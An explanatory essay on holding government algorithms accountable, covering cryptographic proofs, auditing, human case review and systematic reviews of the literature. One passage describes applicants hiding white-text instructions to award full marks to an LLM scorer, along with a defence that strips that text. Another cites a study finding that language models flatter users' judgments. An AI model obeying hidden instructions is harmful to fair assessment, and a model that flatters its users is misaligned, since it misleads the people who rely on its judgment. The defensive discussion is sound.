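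In his design, the agency publishes hashes of its approved model, scoring criteria and instructions in a log that it can't secretly change. The model runs in a protected part of a processor, which even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The processor signs a statement of exactly what software it loaded. For each proposal, the system produces a signed record that links the submitted file, the version the model read, the result and the time.

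| | Kroll and colleagues | Bicakci |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency fixes in advance | Its decision rule | Its model, scoring criteria and instructions |
| What convinces an auditor | A mathematical proof | A statement signed by the processor |
| Whom the auditor has to trust | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | The maker of the processor, and whoever keeps the list of approved versions |
| What it suits | Fairly simple rules | Large language models |

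Applicants can try to cheat a language model in ways that don't work on a table of points, such as hiding an instruction to award full marks in white text on a white page. Bicakci's system would strip out hidden text before the model reads the file and record what it removed, though he admits it can't catch every trick. He also warns of a conflict of interest if the agency keeps the list of approved versions, and would prefer an independent body to do so. He has published a design but no results from a working system.

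### What the proofs leave out

Neither method shows that a rule is fair. Robodebt would have passed Kroll's test easily, because the department could have committed to dividing annual income by 26 and then proved that it had done so in each of hundreds of thousands of cases.

Some properties of a rule can be proved cryptographically. For instance, the benefits office could prove that its hidden rule never uses nationality. But the rule might still use changes of address, and if recent immigrants move more often, it would flag them more often too. Somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable, because a cryptographic proof can't settle that question.

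The proofs don't show that the data is right either. If the office recorded one move twice, it could correctly prove that its rule gives 62 points for two moves. The claimant would find the mistake only by reading her own records, so the second step may help her more than the proof does.

The proof also doesn't cover what people do with the result. An official who stops the payment may have ignored the claimant's letter. In Bicakci's design, a human panel makes the final funding decision and records it separately, so the panel could be badly biased even if the model's score is recorded perfectly.

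Such proofs do not remove the need to see the rule itself. In the SyRI case, the Dutch government could have proved that it had applied the same model to everybody, but the judges would still have needed to know what was in the model to decide whether it justified searching people's records. An agency might even use such proofs to defend more secrecy, by arguing that nobody needs to see a rule that anyone can verify. The methods are therefore most useful to a forum that can also order the agency to reveal the rule.

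### Capture, fees, delay and cost

Regulators may come to favour the organisations they regulate, a problem known as capture. It can begin while lawmakers are still writing the rules. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool, which later let many employers decide that the law didn't cover them. New York's experience also suggests that independent review is a partial remedy. The comptroller didn't depend on the city department and could check its work, so the department had to answer for its failures. But he could only make recommendations, and the department rejected some of them.

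Audits can also turn into box-ticking. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors cited by Gerchick and colleagues worried that this freedom would let dishonest auditors choose flattering data. Local Law 144 covers sex and race but not age or disability, so an audit can also meet every requirement and still miss discrimination. A stricter standard would help, but if it set a fixed pass mark, suppliers would aim to just clear it, with a ratio of 0.81, and improve no further.

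The employer usually chooses and pays its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which some factories went on hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the pollution measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement may not be due to the payment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than discrimination. But a city could copy the arrangement by charging every employer a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

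Delay is the best argument against requiring approval first. Suppose the benefits office must wait a year for permission to use its tool and meanwhile checks 500 random claims a month. It would find about 10 frauds a month instead of 150. If officials still wrongly stopped 20% of the honest claims they checked, they would also stop 98 honest claims a month instead of 70. Delaying a good tool can therefore do harm, and the child-welfare trial, in which access to a score reduced injuries, suggests that the harm can be serious.

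However, if the office would otherwise check nobody, waiting spares honest claimants from suspicion. It also protects them from a tool that is much worse than its supplier promised. The sensible compromise is to make the delay longer when the stakes are higher. The office could run a short trial in which the software scored claims but nobody acted on the scores, then use the results to apply for full approval.

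The cost of oversight should also be compared with the cost of the failures it could prevent. Robodebt cost the Australian government more than half a billion dollars in settlements, on top of the refunds, which is far more than 300 hours of testing the office's reviewers would cost. Most tools will never cause a scandal of that size, so examining a program that sorts office mail as thoroughly as one that stops people's income would be wasteful. A government that saves money by sorting tools into risk levels must make sure that agencies don't choose the lowest level for themselves.

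### The people around the reviewer

Most of these arrangements treat the reviewer as one person facing one system. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that this is a mistake because professionals develop and use their expertise through relationships with other people. In her view, the quality of oversight therefore depends on the reviewer's colleagues, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect.

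In the benefits office, for example, an official who sees two duplicated address changes in a month may think nothing of them. If she mentions them at lunch and five colleagues have seen two each, they have probably found a fault in how the office records addresses. They can get it fixed only if somebody at the supplier listens to them. She may not recognise a duplicate at all unless she can phone the claimant.

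Banks worries that AI will weaken these relationships. A score that looks certain may make a professional less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. This is a reason for concern about officials who consult a chatbot, but it is much less relevant to fraud scores, which aren't tailored to please the user.

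Her essay is theoretical and doesn't test whether closer relationships catch more errors. The child-welfare trial, in which social workers decided in teams, is consistent with her argument. But the researchers varied whether workers had access to the score, not whether they discussed cases, so the trial can't show how much the teamwork contributed.

If Banks is right, an official who does badly alone in a laboratory experiment like Green's might do well among experienced colleagues, or the reverse. An inspector would then have to look beyond each official's accuracy. She could ask how often officials discuss difficult claims, whether claimants can reach the person deciding their case, and what happens to the reasons officials give for their overrides. If nobody tells the supplier that officials rejected 60 flags in March because of duplicated moves, the software will make the same mistake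 in April.

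## What the research literature agrees on and disputes

Selective citation can make almost any view of algorithms look like a consensus. Systematic reviews are a safer guide because reviewers search databases with stated terms and select studies by stated criteria.

In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) used Bovens's definition of accountability to sort research from law, computer science, public administration and other fields. In *State of the Evidence*, written for the Open Government Partnership, Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) looked for evidence of what algorithmic transparency achieves. In *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) examined what happened when public organisations tried to put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice.

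Two more reviews came out in March 2026. Toledo's preprint, *Algorithmic Accountability in Public Administration* (2026), surveyed the general literature on AI in government, while *Conditions of benefits and risks when algorithmic technology is implemented* (2026) covered policing and fraud detection. Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed research on government transparency in general.

| Review | What it covers | What it concludes |
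|---|---|---|
| Wieringa | 242 English articles from 2008 to 2018, of which 93 were central | Accountability takes more than transparency, and needs a forum that can impose consequences |
| Valderrama and colleagues | 41 documents from 2015 to 2022, including 19 journal articles and 9 reports | Transparency is a means to accountability and doesn't guarantee it. Few studies measure its results |
| Gagua and colleagues | 21 empirical studies, such as interviews and case studies, describing 75 measures | The same measure can succeed or fail, depending on staff skills, clear roles and enforcement |
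| Toledo | 45 peer-reviewed publications | The main themes are transparency, explanations, human oversight, ethical governance and public trust |
| *Conditions of benefits and risks when algorithmic technology is implemented* | 157 studies | Results depend on the technology, the people using it and the institutions around them |
| Cucciniello et al. | 187 studies from 1990 to 2015 | Researchers should study more systematically how conditions affect what transparency achieves |

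Toledo's themes describe what scholars write about, so they don't show that any of these things makes an organisation answer for its algorithms.

### Three points of agreement

Three of the six reviews support the claim that **transparency alone doesn't produce accountability**, two of them mainly on conceptual grounds. Wieringa points out that even a fully visible system doesn't show why somebody wanted it or judged it good enough. For example, if the benefits office published its whole table of points, nobody would learn from it why the director accepted 350 false alarms a month. Valderrama and colleagues take the claim from Bovens and other writers.

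Gagua and colleagues counted 26 gains in transparency but only 14 in accountability among the intended results in their 21 studies. In one case, audits showed outsiders more of what an organisation was doing but did not make it accountable.

Three reviews of empirical evidence, mostly from experiments, support the second claim, that **a human reviewer alone isn't a reliable safeguard**. The strongest is Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes over-reliance on automated advice as a critical challenge in medicine, law and public administration. Gagua and colleagues add evidence from real organisations, including three studies in which training led staff to rely more on the AI and weakened their oversight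 of it. The claim is modest, and the child-welfare workers who spotted wrong scores don't contradict it, because they had information of their own and colleagues to consult.

The third claim is that **transparency and human review both need a forum that can act**. Wieringa, Valderrama and colleagues, and Gagua and colleagues all support at least part of it. Much of this support follows from Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum. The definition doesn't show whether a stronger forum would reduce the number of honest claimants who lose their payments.

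A few case studies suggest that oversight works better when it is backed by formal powers. Gagua and colleagues found that audits supported accountability where regulation was strong and the organisation had the capacity to respond. Ethics boards gave people a place to deliberate, but often lacked the authority to put their recommendations into practice. Valderrama and colleagues describe Baykurt's comparison of New York and Seattle. New York published a list of its algorithmic tools, but the list quickly went out of date and citizens had little part in the process. Seattle required public comment and council approval before the city acquired surveillance technology. Baykurt preferred Seattle's approach, but warned that weak city governments may still lack the legal tools to hold powerful suppliers to account. The cities differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of requiring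 council approval.

Agreement among these reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't independent. Valderrama and colleagues cite Wieringa and use the same definition from Bovens. Wieringa found that the articles she read seldom referred to accountability theory, so some of the emphasis on forums comes from the framework she used to sort them. Many of the articles did say that suitable oversight bodies were missing, though few described what such a body should look like.

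### Official principles

Official statements usually list transparency, human oversight and accountability as separate items. Valderrama and colleagues cite two studies of how often transparency appears in AI guidance. It was the most common principle in one study, which covered 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines. In the other, 94% of 36 prominent documents included transparency and explainability.

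The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019. One principle is that organisations should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems", partly so that people can challenge the results. Human oversight appears under a principle on human rights and fairness. A separate principle makes organisations accountable for how their systems work, but it doesn't specify to whom. The benefits office could plausibly say that it follows all three, because it has a web page about the tool, an official who opens each flagged claim and a director who is responsible for both.

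Many governments with different courts and regulators have to agree on such principles, so it is reasonable that the principles don't prescribe a forum. *Government automated-decision-making*, on the OECD's website, also says that transparency is "not an end in itself". A bigger weakness is that a list of principles hides the conflicts between them. Gagua and colleagues found that when people couldn't interpret the information they received, transparency measures tended to make them rely on the AI instead of questioning it. An organisation can therefore follow one principle in a way that undermines another.

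### Does accountability need transparency?

Many researchers think accountability requires transparency. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a paper on city registers, calls transparency "a prerequisite for accountability", and Fox also considers it necessary. The technology scholar danah boyd disagreed in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, a 2016 Data & Society essay, arguing that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" because it is technically untenable and distracts people from the real politics at stake.

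One alternative is to test what a system does without looking inside it. Valderrama and colleagues describe Gender Shades, a project in which two researchers ran photographs through three commercial facial analysis products and found that the products systematically misclassified darker-skinned women. The researchers didn't need the code, but they did need access to the products, which the suppliers sold. Outsiders can't normally feed invented claims into a benefits office's internal software. Another paper in the same review points out that outside testers also can't make anyone change a system.

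Liability is a second alternative. Suppose the benefits office had to pay €500 to every honest claimant whose payment it wrongly stopped, whatever the reason. Claimants could be compensated without anyone knowing how the software scores claims. If a better checklist cut wrongful stops from 70 a month to 20 and cost €10,000 a month, the office would save €15,000 a month by using it.

| Share of wronged claimants who get compensation | Compensation saved by the checklist | Worth the cost to the office? |
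|---|---|---|
| All | €25,000 | Yes |
| One in ten | €2,500 | No |

Liability gives an office a good reason to improve only if enough people discover that its decision was wrong and know how to make a claim. Liability can make it unnecessary to disclose how the software works, but claimants still need information about the decision.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Even if boyd is right, a forum still needs some information, whether or not it is public. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* cites Kroll et al. for the claim that transparency is a prerequisite, but the method Kroll et al. propose lets people check that an office followed a rule without seeing the rule.

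### Should case review be repaired or given less weight?

The case for relying less on human oversight starts from the difficulty of knowing when to overrule a system that is more accurate than the person overseeing it. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives the hypothetical example of DocBot, a medical AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while human doctors manage 80%.

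If the doctor and DocBot make their mistakes independently, 100 patients would divide like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **DocBot right** | 72 | 18 |
| **DocBot wrong** | 8 | 2 |

A doctor who overruled DocBot whenever they disagreed would correct 8 mistakes and add 18. The article also warns that having a human involved may make people feel better about using AI, whether or not it makes them safer.

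The same numbers are a reason to repair case review. Only one of the two is right for 26 patients, and those cases include 8 of DocBot's 10 mistakes. If a disagreement led to another test or a second doctor instead of an automatic override, the hospital could find most of the mistakes by rechecking about a quarter of its patients. The doctor would have to make her own diagnosis before seeing DocBot's.

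The EDPS is among those who want to repair case review. It considers oversight while a system is running potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before anyone is harmed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, acknowledges the evidence that people may supervise AI badly, but sets out what effective oversight requires. Sterz and colleagues consider their conditions more useful in practice than those in the AI Act. Green, by contrast, would make institutional oversight the main safeguard.

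The EDPS counts human oversight as meaningful only if it improves the system's decisions, and Green would likewise allow case review where research shows that it works. The positions differ over what to do when nobody has tested a particular arrangement. Green would keep the agency from using the algorithm until it had evidence, while those who want to repair case review tend to start by giving the reviewer better training, information and authority. For a tool that can stop someone's income, Green has the better argument, because the agency can more easily pay for a test than claimants can cope with wrong decisions.

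The answer may also vary between public services. Putri and Syahrina (2026) reviewed how automation changes officials' discretion and found that discretion shrank most in standardised work such as employment services and least in policing. Courts and welfare offices kept more human involvement than employment services. A rule that relies on individual judgment will do little where software has left officials almost nothing to decide.

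### Is more disclosure the best next step?

*AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, argues that states have a duty to disclose their use of technology. It bases this duty mainly on the right to information in human rights treaties and national constitutions. The argument doesn't depend on whether disclosure leads to a sanction. For example, a claimant may have a right to know that software scored her even if she never complains.

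Requests for information also show how much remains hidden. Valderrama and colleagues describe three attempts to get it.

| Who asked | What they asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Fink (2018) | Collected 73 American requests that mentioned an algorithm or source code | The algorithm or code in 21 cases |
| Brauneis and Goodman (2018) | Sent 42 requests about six American prediction programmes | The algorithm and substantial details for one programme, in Allegheny County |
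| Brandão and colleagues (2022) | Sent 40 questions to 30 Brazilian cities about facial recognition on public transport | Replies from 20 cities. Of the 14 that used it, six answered every question |

Brauneis and Goodman suspected that, for some governments, only the supplier had the information. They suggested requiring disclosure in the contract. *Government automated-decision-making* warns that a push for transparency could discourage companies from bidding for public work. A government might accept losing some bidders if the alternative is software it can't explain to a court.

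Valderrama and colleagues found no reported case of anyone gaming a government algorithm in the documents they reviewed. This only slightly weakens the usual argument for secrecy, that disclosure would help people game the system, because those who succeed don't report it and few agencies have disclosed enough to make gaming possible.

Other researchers doubt that more disclosure should come first. The ethicist Johnson argues that the debate focuses too narrowly on opaque algorithms, when accountability is a social practice that also needs actors, forums and shared norms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* warns that registers may burden citizens who are poorly prepared to understand them, and that registers need more work before they can support accountability. In a study of policing, one interviewee feared that the UK's transparency template would give people enough information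 to worry them but not enough to reassure them.

The best next step depends on what is already public. In the Brazilian cities that didn't reply, residents might reasonably start by asking whether the system exists. Where a register already lists the benefits office's tool, an ombudsman who could make the office answer would probably help more than adding ten fields to the register.

### What researchers have measured

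There is little evidence on accountability itself. Valderrama and colleagues report that few studies measure the results of algorithmic transparency, and the experiments they found mostly measured trust. Two of these experiments used scenarios in which nobody had to answer to a forum. In one, 897 Dutch people imagined a visa refusal or a decision to search a home for welfare fraud, and explanations made the algorithms seem more trustworthy. In the other, 1,460 American adults rated the government lower after reading about biased or opaque algorithms.

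Trust is a poor substitute for accountability because a good explanation can make a bad tool seem trustworthy. Lower trust isn't always useful either. In a third experiment, 200 people used a model to help judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Showing them the words behind the model's prediction, or its confidence score, reduced their trust mainly when the model was right, and they made more mistakes.

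Researchers could measure accountability more directly. Wieringa describes an "accountability cube" that scores a relationship separately on how much information the actor gives, how much discussion follows and what consequences the forum (the body the actor answers to) imposes. A benefits office, for example, might score high on information, low on discussion and zero on consequences. Researchers would learn much more from repeating the exercise at similar offices with different regulators than from another survey of trust.

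Most research on human oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a paper about developers who supervise AI software agents. Researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their actual jobs.

Failures probably take up too much of the literature, at least in some fields. *Conditions of benefits and risks when algorithmic technology is implemented* found that social scientists concentrate on the risks of policing and fraud algorithms, while engineers concentrate on their potential benefits, so reading only one field gives a distorted picture. Gagua and colleagues counted 28 accountability failures among the unintended results, twice the number of intended gains. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of attempts fail, because a single study could supply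 several results, one of the 21 studies was about Robodebt, and the researchers often had to infer what had caused an outcome when the original study didn't say.

Most of the evidence comes from rich Western countries. Of the 41 documents that Valderrama and colleagues reviewed, 19 came from or concerned the United States, 16 Europe and only three Latin America. They think their English search terms may partly explain this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership acknowledge a similar bias towards North America and Europe in their review of policies. Nine of Gagua and colleagues' 21 studies were Scandinavian, and the team found that explanations and public participation worked better where people already trusted public institutions. A method that succeeds in Finland may therefore work less well in a country where claimants have good reason to distrust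 the benefits office.

The reviews are also better evidence about governments than about AI companies, since all but Wieringa's focus on the public sector and hers covers nothing after 2018. The difference matters because a city council can stop a benefits office from using new software but can't control what OpenAI tests.
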